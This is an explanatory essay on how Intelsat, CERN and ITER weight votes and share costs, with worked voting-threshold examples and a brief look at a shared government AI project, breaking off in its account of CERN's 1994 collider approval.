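# Who decides in a jointly funded technical project: the voting and contribution rules of Intelsat, CERN and ITER, and their use for a shared AI project

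## What the founding agreement of a joint project has to settle

Governments sometimes jointly build something that each would rather not pay for alone, such as a particle accelerator, a satellite network or an experimental fusion reactor. They sign a treaty, create an organisation to own the facility and split the cost, usually unevenly. One government may pay half and another a few per cent. Each has to defend the spending at home and wants a say over the budget, the design and the choice of director. The treaty therefore has to settle how much control a government's contribution gives it, often before anyone knows what the project will cost or whether it will work. Intelsat, CERN and ITER settled this differently, and all three have run long enough to show some of the consequences.

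Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, dates from 1964, when the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own and run a worldwide satellite communications system. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, the first satellite went up in 1965 and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to carry the moon landing. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took some of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of the resulting company on 17 July 2025 (SES, 2025). The intergovernmental part survives as ITSO, which has 149 member states, requires no money from them, and oversees the public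 service obligations that SES took on with the purchase (ITSO, 2026).

Twelve states founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory at Geneva, by signing the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The convention came into force in September 1954 and limits CERN to fundamental research with no military purpose. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members. The laboratory has built a series of accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, first circulated beams in 2008, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN switched the collider off in mid-2026 to upgrade it and should restart it in 2030.

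ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members are the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris, and it took effect the next year. According to ITER (2026), Europe as host pays almost half the construction cost and the other six split the rest equally, which works out at roughly 9% each. The machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the hot gas where fusion happens. By late November 2026, seven of the nine modules of its core were in place and the last two were due by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). A deputy head of the project said in an interview that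 full scientific operation should follow in the mid-2030s (Xinhua, *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion*, 2026).

### What the drafters have to decide

The founding agreement first has to settle what counts as a contribution. The simplest form is money, which CERN's member states owe every year. ITER's members may also contribute components, materials, services and seconded staff. Members need to agree on the value of these in-kind contributions, because a one-off magnet, for example, has no market price and the member that makes it has an incentive to overstate its value. Intelsat's members contributed capital, on which they earned a return, and paid separately as customers whenever they used the satellites.

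The treaty also has to set each member's contribution share, the percentage of the project's cost that it bears. Members can base the shares on a formula, as CERN and Intelsat did, or negotiate them, as ITER's members did. CERN's council revises its scale every three years on the basis of national income, and Intelsat began with estimates of international telephone traffic. A formula spares members later arguments because the shares adjust as economies or traffic change. ITER's members can change their shares only by unanimous decision, so a country whose economy has outgrown the others since 2006 pays the same fraction until all the members, itself included, agree to change it.

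The agreement then has to settle whether members' votes depend on their contributions. Under equal voting, each member state has one vote regardless of what it pays. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually based on what they pay. Even then, a member's voting share (its percentage of all votes) can differ from its contribution share, because the drafters can cap the largest member's votes or guarantee the smallest a minimum. CERN uses equal voting for most business, Intelsat weighted votes by members' use of its system, and the ITER treaty requires unanimity on some matters and uses weighted votes on the rest.

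Routine business can usually pass by a simple majority, more than half of the votes. For more serious matters, a treaty may require a supermajority (a higher threshold, such as two thirds) or unanimity. ITER requires unanimity to choose the director-general, change the cost sharing or admit new members, among other decisions. The list of decisions that require unanimity can matter more than the voting shares, because having few votes does a member little harm if the two or three decisions it cares about most need its consent.

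A founding agreement can make access to the results depend on what each member contributes, or it can grant access regardless. CERN makes its findings generally available, so a physicist in a country that pays nothing can read the same papers as one in Germany. ITER's members agreed to share the scientific benefits equally and the other benefits equitably, which is a vaguer term. Intelsat gave all its members free access to inventions and technical data, but it awarded contracts to their companies in proportion to investment only where price and quality were competitive. Treaties set out these rules separately from the voting rules, but the two interact. A government that receives all the scientific results for a tenth of the cost has less reason to fight over its voting share than one whose votes determine what it receives.

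Some members fall behind on their contributions or leave. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The drafters have to decide whether a member in arrears keeps its vote, how much notice a departing member must give, and what it still owes. At CERN, a state normally loses its vote once its arrears exceed two years' contributions. A member that leaves ITER still owes its full share of the construction cost.

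### Why large and small payers may both refuse

A government that expects to pay most of the cost can refuse to sign a treaty that would let the others outvote it and spend its money. A government that expects to pay little can also refuse if its vote would never change an outcome and it could buy the finished product later. The strength of either threat depends on what each side could do without the other.

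Intelsat is instructive because the United States and its European partners were so unequal. The United States had a long lead in the technology. COMSAT, the private company that Congress created in 1962 to organise the satellite system with other nations, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed anything. American officials wanted weighted voting and kept the talks away from the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries there to insist on one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but gave up the idea when they looked at the state of their own technology.

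Despite its stronger position, the United States did not keep all the control, because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union that an imposed system would have spoiled, and because it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The interim agreements therefore gave the United States a majority of the votes but required some allied support for important decisions. Forethought takes this as evidence that both a dominant member and its allies can accept weighted voting with supermajorities. But this is one case, and the United States obtained those terms only by promising to renegotiate them later, when everyone expected Europe to be stronger.

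CERN's founders were similarly worried that a state might ratify early and end up paying for a laboratory the others had abandoned. Their convention could take effect only when seven states had ratified it, those states accounted for at least 75% of the contributions, and Switzerland, the host, was among them. The first two conditions meant that neither many small contributors nor a few large ones could start the organisation alone. They work like a double majority, a rule that a decision must pass two counts, for example a majority of the states and a majority of the money they contribute.

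### A project with three members

To see the effect of these rules, suppose that A pays 60% of a project's cost, B pays 25% and C pays 15%, and that under weighted voting each one's share of the votes equals its share of the cost.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, more than half | A alone | A alone |
| Weighted votes, at least two thirds | A with either B or C | A alone, or B and C together |
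| Weighted votes, at least four fifths | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
| Equal votes, more than half | Any two members | Any two members |
| Double majority of members and money | A with either B or C | A alone, or B and C together |
| Unanimity | All three together | Any one member |

If decisions need a simple majority of weighted votes, A can decide every vote alone. B holds a quarter of the votes and C nearly a sixth, but they cannot change a result even by voting together. Such a treaty lets them attend meetings and be consulted, and they may still sign if that is all they want.

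Under a two-thirds threshold, A's 60 votes are no longer enough, so A needs the support of either B or C. B and C together form a blocking coalition, a group large enough to stop a decision by withholding support. B pays ten percentage points more than C but gets no extra voting power, since A can reach the threshold with either B's 25 votes or C's 15.

Raising the threshold further can leave a small member with less influence. At four fifths, every decision needs both A and B, because together they hold 85% of the votes, while A and C hold only 75%. C's vote then never changes the result. C matters again only if the threshold rises above 85%, at which point every member has a veto. Drafters who pick a round number because it sounds cautious can therefore strip a member of all influence without meaning to.

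Equal voting instead lets B and C adopt a budget that A opposes, though they supply only 40% of the money. Requiring "at least two thirds" of the votes does not protect A, because any two of the three members hold exactly two thirds. Requiring "more than two thirds" would make all three votes necessary.

The double majority avoids both extremes. B and C are a majority of the members but do not contribute enough of the money, while A contributes enough but is only one member. With three members, the result is the same as under weighted votes with a two-thirds threshold. In a larger group, the two rules can give different results. If A pays 60% and four others pay 10% each, A needs one partner to reach two thirds of the weighted votes, but two partners to form a majority of the five members.

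### Control that does not come from votes

These calculations leave out what a member can do outside the council, such as refuse to pay. Suppose B and C use their equal votes to adopt a budget over A's objection. If A then withholds its contribution, the project has only 40% of its planned funding, so B and C will probably talk to A before they vote. C's 15% is easier to replace, unless C pays in equipment that nobody else makes. South Korea, which bears about an eleventh of ITER's construction cost, manufactured four of the nine vacuum vessel sectors around which the assembly teams build the modules, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. It could have held up the whole machine by not delivering them.

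Hosting the site gives a member another kind of control. ITER must obey French law on safety, licensing and the environment, and council decisions on those subjects need Europe's agreement whatever the weighted vote. In June 2026 ITER announced that the French nuclear safety regulator had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which helps with cost and schedule. All seven members benefit from that decision, but only Europe had a regulator involved in it. In return for hosting, Europe gives up the right to withdraw, which every other member has once the treaty has been in force for ten years, and France takes over the plant for dismantling at the end.

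The American company COMSAT ran Intelsat for its first fifteen years, and the American government controlled the rockets that launched its early satellites. The other partners could vote to refuse a contract, but they had no alternative way to put a satellite into orbit.

Treaty terms can also protect a member that the others might want to remove. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia keeps a role in ITER despite European Union sanctions. Politics and the need for Russian parts may partly explain this, but the ITER agreement alone would make removal hard, because it has no article on expulsion and every party, including Russia, would have to ratify the addition of one.

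Governments that wanted to build advanced AI together would face the same questions, but private companies would be in a stronger position than they were in any of the three older projects. In March 2025 Forethought observed that companies lead AI development and that almost all the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, are privately owned. It added that the cost and energy needs of the most advanced systems might yet require state involvement. A joint project would have to buy or rent compute, or persuade its owners to join, before its members had much to vote on.

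## Weighting votes by investment and use: Intelsat

For its first eight and a half years, Intelsat assigned each member a single percentage, called its quota, that set its share of the construction cost, its share in the ownership of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists all the quotas. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so the United States, with a quota of 61%, owed $122 million and had 61 votes. Vatican City, with a quota of 0.05%, owed $100,000 and had 0.05 votes.

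The negotiators wanted each country's quota to match its use of the satellites, which had not yet been launched, so they worked from forecasts of telephone traffic. An American paper of October 1967, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, describes the method. Planners at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for the field, had met in Rome in 1963 to forecast long-distance traffic for 1968, and experts refined the figures in Montreal in April 1964. The negotiators counted the calls that were suitable for satellites. The paper acknowledges that the data were incomplete and gave too little weight to uses other than speech and to regions where satellites would bring modern communications for the first time.

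The way Intelsat counted use also helped the United States. According to Forethought, it included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so American traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted.

When a new country joined, every existing quota shrank in proportion. The founders capped newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%, so new members could not reduce a founder's quota below 83% of its initial size. For the United States, which started with 61.0%, that floor was 50.6%. Forethought gives almost the same floor, 50.5%, but puts the initial American share at 60.1%, which cannot be right, because 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, less than a majority. The United States could therefore lose its majority only through its own choices, such as declining to pay towards costs above the first $200 million, which the agreement left optional for every member.

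### The 12.5-point rule

The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business, such as approving a particular ground station, and the United States could win such a vote alone. But the committee could not meet with only the United States present, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes besides those of the largest member.

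Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support. They included the type of satellite, the budget, contracts above $500,000, launches, charges to users, the quotas of new members and the manager's pay. To pass such a decision, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States, the largest member, had 61 votes, so the threshold was 73.5. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States, and the United States needed at least 12.5 of their votes.

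| Partners voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

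No single partner could supply the votes the United States needed. The European members together held 30.5, and if they all voted no, the United States could turn only to Canada, Australia and Japan, which would leave it four votes short. The other European members could still block a decision if Italy voted with the United States, but not if Switzerland did too.

The last column shows what happened after a deadlock. If the committee had not decided within sixty days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. This applied only to decisions on the satellite type, budget items, contracts and launches, and only where they concerned the early satellites and the first global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on including these three countries in the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated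 as a bloc. The United Kingdom held 8.4 votes, just too few to meet the lower requirement alone. The drafters very likely chose 8.5 with the countries' quotas in mind.

Europe could therefore delay the first satellites by two months but could not stop them if the other three sided with Washington. It could indefinitely block decisions on charges, admissions, the committee's rules of procedure and the manager's pay.

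All this holds for the original quotas, but the founders' quotas shrank with each admission while the thresholds stayed at fixed numbers of votes. Canada, Australia and Japan would drop below 8.5 votes as soon as anyone joined, and would then need another partner. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the total, the United States could reach the 12.5 votes by combining theirs with those of Canada, Australia and Japan, and a united Europe could no longer block anything on the list. From 1966 the committee admitted small countries at 0.05% each, so reaching 4.4% would have taken nearly ninety of them, though a few larger newcomers could have reached it much sooner. A drafter who sets a threshold as a fixed number of votes should recalculate who can pass or block a decision under the membership expected in ten years.

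### Why each side signed

The American government needed willing partners and foreign ground stations, and it was also in a hurry. According to Forethought, telephone companies planned to expand the transatlantic cables greatly by 1966, which could have ruined the business case for satellites. The American telephone company AT&T was ready to build its own network, which would use satellites in medium orbits and serve mostly rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve poorer countries with simpler ground equipment.

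The choice of satellite was therefore the decision that mattered most to the United States, and it had to be made early. The sixty-day rule made it very likely that the United States would get the satellite it preferred. The limits it accepted applied mostly to later, more commercial questions, on which it had less to lose by compromising.

The Europeans, who could not build a rival system, gained access to the technology, part-ownership and, if they voted together, a veto over prices and the manager's pay. The American promise to renegotiate also had a timetable. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members were to aim for a new treaty by January 1970. The new arrangements had to be open to every member of the ITU, protect existing investments and let all parties contribute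 to general policy.

The weakness of this promise was that the interim agreement would stay in force until its replacement took effect, so a failed negotiation would have left the American majority in place. Forethought reports that the American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The replacement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's structure to both technology and politics. The interim voting rules fit that description, since the quotas were based on traffic forecasts and the thresholds were set by bargaining.

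### COMSAT as shareholder and manager

The 61 American votes belonged to a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Each government could either sign the operating terms itself or name a telecommunications body to sign for it, and the United States named COMSAT. The company was formed on 1 February 1963, according to its anniversary history (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers had six of the fifteen seats on its board, the public shareholders had six, and the American president appointed three directors.

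The interim agreement also made COMSAT the manager of the whole system. It drew up the annual budgets, recommended which satellites to build, selected contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. It also cast more than half of the votes on the committee that judged those recommendations. Under a simple majority rule, COMSAT could have approved its own proposals alone. The list of fourteen decisions limited this power, since COMSAT needed 12.5 votes from its partners to approve its own budget and fee. The partners could also inspect its accounts and nominate technicians to help assess designs, although COMSAT had to agree to the people chosen.

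These checks worked on proposals that reached the committee but did less to limit what COMSAT chose to propose. A manager decides which designs to study and how to present the costs, and a partner with a few engineers in Washington would have struggled to offer an alternative. By the late 1960s several members wanted an international secretariat to take over at least some of the manager's work.

### Renegotiating the American veto

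The United States opened the discussion in October 1967 with its paper on quotas. The paper proposed resetting investment shares every year to match use, limiting any member to 50% of the votes, and requiring two thirds of the votes for every substantive decision. Fixed quotas had become awkward even for their main beneficiary, and the paper predicted a substantial gap between quotas and use by 1969.

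Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes has a veto, so a 50% limit was a smaller concession than it sounded. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal State Department paper, shows that the Americans knew this. It predicted that the American vote would stay above one third for at least three to five years if votes followed use. It also recorded that the countries of CETS, a European conference on satellite communications, wanted a rule under which the largest investors could not impose or prevent a decision, whether alone or in groups of two or three.

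Doyle and Miller thought that a permanent American veto was unobtainable and considered how to give it up. The United States could accept fewer votes, or it could keep its votes and accept a rule that one, two or three members could never block a decision by themselves. They much preferred the rule, because it would preserve American voting power for passing proposals and they were confident that the United States could always find a couple of allies on anything important. They also suggested asking for something in return, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years.

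In the end the United States accepted fewer votes and a rule that kept small groups from blocking decisions. The members settled the text in May 1971, after two conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* puts the number of founding nations at eighty-five. The treaty could take effect only when two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the quotas, had joined it. Because the United States still held more than half of the quotas, the other members could not replace the old terms without its consent.

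### The three bodies after 1973

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) divided authority among three bodies. The "signatories" in the table are the public or private telecommunications organisations that provided the money. A government could also be its own signatory.

| Body | Members | Votes | Needed for decisions of substance | Main powers |
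|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member states | One each | Two thirds of those present and voting | General policy, amendments, confirming the director general |
| Meeting of Signatories | All signatories | One each | Two thirds of those present and voting | Capital ceiling, general rules on charges and access, threshold for board seats |
| Board of Governors | Larger signatories and groups of smaller ones | By use, with a 40% cap | Either of two majorities, explained below | Budgets, contracts, satellites, charges |

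Forethought's summary of the 1973 structure lists the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote there. This matters because the Meeting had some financial power. Intelsat began with a ceiling of $500 million on its net capital and outstanding commitments. The board could exceed the ceiling by a tenth, but anything more needed the approval of two thirds of the signatories. In that vote, a country that used the system for one call in two thousand had the same vote as the United States. The Meeting could raise the ceiling or set general rules on charges only when the board recommended it, so the small investors could reject such proposals but not initiate them.

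The Assembly ranked above the board but had less to do. It met every two years and could send the board its views on policy, which the board had to consider but did not have to follow. The treaty also barred each body from interfering with the powers of another. This was close to what American officials had wanted. Doyle and Miller had advised giving the Assembly whatever would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality" while leaving the basic decisions to the board. They accepted that such a body would have to give each nation one vote.

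After the Assembly approved an amendment, states also had to ratify it. It took effect when two thirds of the states had ratified it, provided that those states or their signatories held two thirds of the investment, or when 85% of the states had ratified it, whatever they had invested. The second route prevented a very large investor from blocking a change that nearly everyone else wanted.

### Seats and votes on the board

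A signatory qualified for a seat on the board through its investment share, the treaty's new name for a member's stake in the capital. The minimum share was initially that of the thirteenth-largest investor. Each year after that, the Meeting of Signatories set a minimum that would produce about twenty governors. Smaller signatories could pool their shares to reach it. Any five signatories from the same region could also claim a joint seat regardless of their investment, with a limit of two such groups per region and five in all.

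The seats for regional groups addressed a problem with the interim committee, where a seat required 1.5% of the quotas. Thirteen Arab countries had combined to share one representative, and Doyle and Miller expected that many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia could reach 1.5% only by forming similarly large groups. Under the new rule these countries could be represented, but with only as many votes as their use of the system entitled them to.

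A governor's votes came from the investment share, with two adjustments. First, use of the satellites counted toward votes only if it was for international public services or for domestic services that crossed the sea, foreign territory or severe natural barriers. A member that used them for ordinary domestic calls paid for a larger stake but got no votes for that part. Second, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and any excess was split equally among the other governors.

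Dividing the votes above the 40% cap equally among the other governors favoured the smallest of them. Suppose a board has 25 governors and the largest is entitled to 52% of the votes. That governor keeps 40%, though the investor it represents still pays 52% of the capital, and the other 24 each receive half a percentage point. A governor with 1% rises to 1.5%, a 50% increase, while one with 12% rises to 12.5%, an increase of about 4%.

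If the governors could not agree unanimously, they could pass a decision of substance in either of two ways:

- at least four governors in favour, holding at least two thirds of the votes
- all the governors but three in favour, whatever their votes

These figures closely match the European demand of 1968. The three largest investors could not impose a decision even if they held most of the votes, because the weighted majority had to include four governors. Nor could any three investors block a decision, because all but three governors could pass it regardless of votes. Opponents had to deny a proposal both majorities, which took at least four governors and more than a third of the votes.

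A member at the 40% cap now needed much more support than under the interim rules. To pass an important decision, it had needed 12.5 votes from others, and now it needed almost 27, from at least three governors. It had been able to block anything alone, but now needed three other governors to join it, though they could be the smallest on the board. That was one more than the two allies Doyle and Miller had been sure of finding. The United States' loss of power was moderate, because overruling it still required almost every other governor to agree.

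In February 1969 the United States argued that COMSAT should manage the system for the foreseeable future. COMSAT kept its seat as the American signatory but lost the management in stages. The treaty gave it a six-year contract that reimbursed its costs and paid a fixed fee. A director general answerable to the board had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT until the contract ended.

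### What a member paid when its use rose

Under the 1973 rules, a signatory's investment share equalled its percentage of total satellite use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each signatory owed over the previous six months, and recalculated the shares every 1 March. No share could fall below 0.05%.

This example applies the treaty's rules to invented figures. A member's share of total use rises from 4% to 6%. Intelsat's assets have a net value of $300 million, and users pay $110 million in charges over the year. Of that, $50 million covers running costs, $30 million repays capital to the signatories and $30 million compensates them for the use of their money.

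| | With 4% of use | With 6% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Investment share | 4% | 6% |
| Votes on the board, if all its use counts | 4% | 6% |
| Stake in the assets | $12.0m | $18.0m |
| Charges paid as a user | $4.4m | $6.6m |
| Capital repaid | $1.2m | $1.8m |
| Compensation for use of capital | $1.2m | $1.8m |
| Charges less money received | $2.0m | $3.0m |

When the shares change, the member must buy the extra two percentage points, which costs $6 million. Intelsat collects the money and passes it to the signatories whose shares have fallen. If the board also calls for $50 million to build a new satellite, the member owes $3 million of that instead of $2 million. The member's extra votes take effect at the next regular Meeting of Signatories.

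A member without the $6 million could ask to keep its old share, provided that other members volunteered to take up the difference. With 6% of the use and a 4% share, it would pay $6.6 million in charges and get back $2.4 million, a net cost of $4.2 million. It would avoid investing more capital, but it would in effect be renting part of the system from the other members and would have fewer votes than its use would justify.

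When shares match use, the net yearly cost in the bottom row is the member's part of the running costs, which is 6% of $50 million, or $3 million. Higher charges would not change that, since the member would get the extra money back as compensation, so members have little reason to fight over charges. Fixed quotas give them a reason, because a heavy user with a small quota wants low charges and a large investor with little traffic wants high ones.

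Signatories bought and sold shares at the original cost of the assets less depreciation and debts, adjusted for any compensation overpaid or still owed. An early investor whose share shrank got its money back but made no profit on the sale, even if the system had become much more valuable. Its return came from the annual compensation, which the board had to set close to world interest rates with an allowance for risk.

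### Whether voting by use entrenched the early users

The American share was first reduced by negotiated terms and later depended on traffic. It started at 61% in 1964, and admitting new members could lower it to no less than about 50.6%. From 1973, the United States could cast at most 40% of the board's votes. Shares were adjusted every March, and once its share was below that cap, the United States would lose votes if other countries' use had grown faster than its own. Its only guaranteed minimum was the 0.05% that every member had.

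Forethought reports that the interim committee reached most of its decisions unanimously, so the members seldom needed to count these votes in the early years. The thresholds may still have affected those decisions, because a manager that knows it must find 12.5 votes will drop proposals that cannot get them, and the record will show unanimity either way. Members did disagree about the organisation's future. Notes in the margins of the American draft treaty of February 1969 grade each idea in the committee's report by the support it had received. All the members wanted an assembly and a board, but the procedure for replacing the manager had only "substantial support", three grades lower.

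The case for tying votes to use is strongest for the board's decisions. The board chose satellites, approved contracts and set charges, and the heaviest users bore most of the cost of a mistake. Doyle and Miller made this argument for weighting the board's votes. Tying votes to use also stopped a rich country from buying control of a system it did not need. This was a practical concern, since almost every member had at some time asked for a larger share than it had.

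Small and poor countries could object that use reflects wealth. The 1964 forecasts were of telephone traffic, and many of these countries had few telephones and no modern links abroad. A country that most needed satellites could therefore have very little traffic and very few votes on what to build. The annual reset partly answers this objection, because shares rose and fell with traffic, and an early investor whose share fell could not keep its votes or charge a premium for giving them up. Intelsat's shares were much easier to change than ITER's, which require every member's agreement.

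The reset could not undo decisions the early users had already made. By 1973 the committee had chosen its satellites and covered the globe under quotas that gave one member a majority. A country that joined in 1970 could gain votes on the next generation of satellites but had no say over the first. The choice of geostationary satellites probably suited poorer countries, because the American government had wanted them partly to reach those countries. But the voting rule did not ensure this outcome. If AT&T's preferences had prevailed in Washington, the same 61 votes could have been used to approve a system for the North Atlantic.

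The formula also assumed that each country had one main user, which was also its investor, as was the case when national monopolies ran the telephones. In 1997, Gleason, a US telecommunications official, testified that the structure was a way for these monopolies to spread the financial risk of satellites, and that it had become hard to sustain now that private companies were willing to provide the same services. A member that moved its traffic to a competitor lost votes at the next reset, so the heaviest remaining users gained influence as others left, until the members privatised the system in 2001.

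## One vote per state and a second count by money: CERN

CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, whereas Intelsat tied votes to investment from the start. In 2026 Germany pays CERN about 120 times as much as Estonia does. Since 1991 the committee that advises the council on finance has also counted votes a second time, by how much each state contributes, which gives the large payers some protection.

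CERN's convention bases contributions on net national income at factor cost. This is roughly what a country's workers and owners of capital earn, after an allowance for wear on buildings and machines and without taxes on goods. The formula averages the three latest years for which statistics exist. The convention calls for a new scale every three years, but the council now approves one for each year. The largest and smallest shares on CERN's scale for 2026 are:

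| Member state | Contribution share | Million Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | 185.7 |
| France | 12.96% | 159.7 |
| Italy | 9.64% | 118.8 |
| Spain | 7.01% | 86.4 |
| Bulgaria | 0.42% | 5.2 |
| Serbia | 0.32% | 3.9 |
| Slovenia | 0.27% | 3.4 |
| Estonia | 0.17% | 2.1 |
| All 25 members | 100% | 1,232.1 |

The council can depart from the formula if two thirds of all members agree. It can cap the percentage that any state pays towards a programme and adjust a state's contribution for special circumstances, such as a low income per head. In June 1994, CERN (1994) announced a 40% reduction for Spain that year, shrinking to 10% by 1998, because of the country's economic difficulties. A state that pays a reduced contribution keeps its full vote.

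Countries that join late make a special payment towards what the others have already spent on accelerators, which lowers the older members' bills. Associate members pay but have no vote. India, an associate, owes 18.9 million francs for 2026, more than each of eleven full members owes.

### Majorities of states

By default, the convention requires a simple majority of the member states present and voting. More serious decisions need two thirds, and a few must be unanimous. The council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) and the Finance Committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022) list the requirements. The last column of this table gives the share of contributions that must come from the states supporting the committee's recommendation.

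| Decision | States needed in the council | Money needed in the Finance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member, amending the convention | All | No test |
| Appointing or dismissing the director-general | Two thirds of all members | No test |
| A project outside the Medium-Term Plan | Two thirds of all members | 70% of those present and 51% of all |
| The scale of contributions | Two thirds of all members | 51% of all |
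| The annual budget | Two thirds of those voting | 70% of those present and 51% of all |
| The Medium-Term Plan | More than half of those voting | 70% of those present and 51% of all |
| The annual accounts | More than half of those voting | 51% of all |

Abstentions affect the two kinds of two-thirds majority differently. Two thirds of all members means 17 of the current 25, so a state that abstains or is absent makes the decision harder to pass. The budget needs only two thirds of the states that vote. If five of the 25 abstain, 14 of the other 20 are enough.

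Under these rules alone, the 17 states that contribute least could adopt a budget over the objections of the other eight. In 2026 those 17 states supply 22.7% of the money.

### The second count

Every member state has a seat and one vote on the Finance Committee. The committee awards contracts itself, by a simple majority of states, with no second count by money. On the budget and most other financial matters, it makes recommendations to the council. It tries to reach consensus first and votes if that fails.

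A recommendation on the budget, the Medium-Term Plan (CERN's rolling forecast of its spending and income) or a large separate project needs the majority of states that the convention prescribes. The states in favour must also pay at least 70% of the total contributions of the states present and at least 51% of the total contributions of all members.

Under the 70% test, an abstention counts as a vote against. Suppose all 25 states attend a meeting, 23 vote for a budget recommendation, and Germany and France abstain because their ministries have sent no instructions. The vote by state is unanimous because abstentions are left out of that count. But the 23 states pay only 66.6% of the contributions, so the recommendation fails although no state voted against it. A large contributor can therefore hold up a budget without openly opposing it.

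The 51% test matters only when large contributors are absent and the states present represent less than about 73% of all contributions. If Germany and Britain both stayed away, for example, the remaining states would represent 64.5% of contributions. A budget could then meet the 70% test with the support of states paying only 45% of the total, but the 51% test would block it.

This protection has a legal weakness because the money tests rest on council resolutions and committee rules, which cannot override the convention. The convention gives each state one vote, and amending it requires written acceptance by every member. If the Finance Committee refuses to recommend a proposal, the council discusses it and sends it back to CERN's management for changes or to the committee for another look. If the committee refuses again, the council may vote anyway, with one vote per state. Intelsat's sixty-day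 rule also made a blocked proposal easier to pass, but the CERN rule sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable time".

The cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) shows that the report needed a simple majority of states and 51% of contributions in the Finance Committee, but only the simple majority in the Council a day later.

Seventeen states could even rewrite the committee's terms of reference, since that takes two thirds of all members, regardless of how much they contribute. In practice, the large payers are protected because the other members do not want to use these powers. CERN's 2002 *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* records that the council was in principle free to contradict the Finance Committee but had never done so. The council can also decide that a matter of major importance needs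 consensus, which its rules define as general support without a vote and with no member objecting. Any one state can then block a decision on that matter, whatever it pays.

### The Large Hadron Collider, 1994

The large contributors were pressing for control of spending well before the collider came to a vote. In February 1986, when the council set up a review of CERN's costs, the British delegation asked it to consider cutting contributions by as much as 25% in real terms, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British parliament. On 20 December 1991 the council adopted a first double majority procedure. On the same day it resolved that the Large Hadron Collider was the right machine for CERN's future, according to CERN's dated list, *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*.

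The collider came up for approval on 24 June 1994, when CERN had 19 members. The council's president, Hubert Curien, asked for a vote from the states that were ready to decide. Seventeen voted in favour, but the votes of Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Portugal were subject to confirmation by their governments. That left twelve firm votes, one short of two thirds of all members. Germany and Britain said they were strongly committed to the project but not yet ready to vote.

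Once the five governments had confirmed, the supporters would have had more than enough states to approve the collider under the convention. But the delegates left the session formally open for almost six months instead of using that majority.

The education minister Baroness Blatch explained the British government's position in the House of Lords on 18 July (Hansard, 1994). She said that Britain and Germany wanted an additional contribution from the two host states, France and Switzerland. She also complained that four countries together paid 70% of CERN's budget, yet ten that paid 8% between them could vote for an increase in expenditure.

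Her account of the rules was rather imprecise. She said that "55 per cent" was enough to vote an increase, but didn't specify whether she meant states or money. Ten of 19 members is 53%, but if she meant money, ten states contributing 8% would have fallen far short. The convention required two thirds of the voting states to approve a budget, so ten could have passed one only if at least four of the others abstained or were absent. Her underlying complaint was still fair, because 13 states, enough for two thirds even if all 19 voted, could have passed a budget without any of the four largest contributors.

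The council approved the collider by consensus on 16 December 1994. CERN (1994) announced the terms the same day:

- France and Switzerland would make voluntary contributions to the project, on top of their normal ones.
- Germany would go on paying 22.5% of the budget until the end of 1998.
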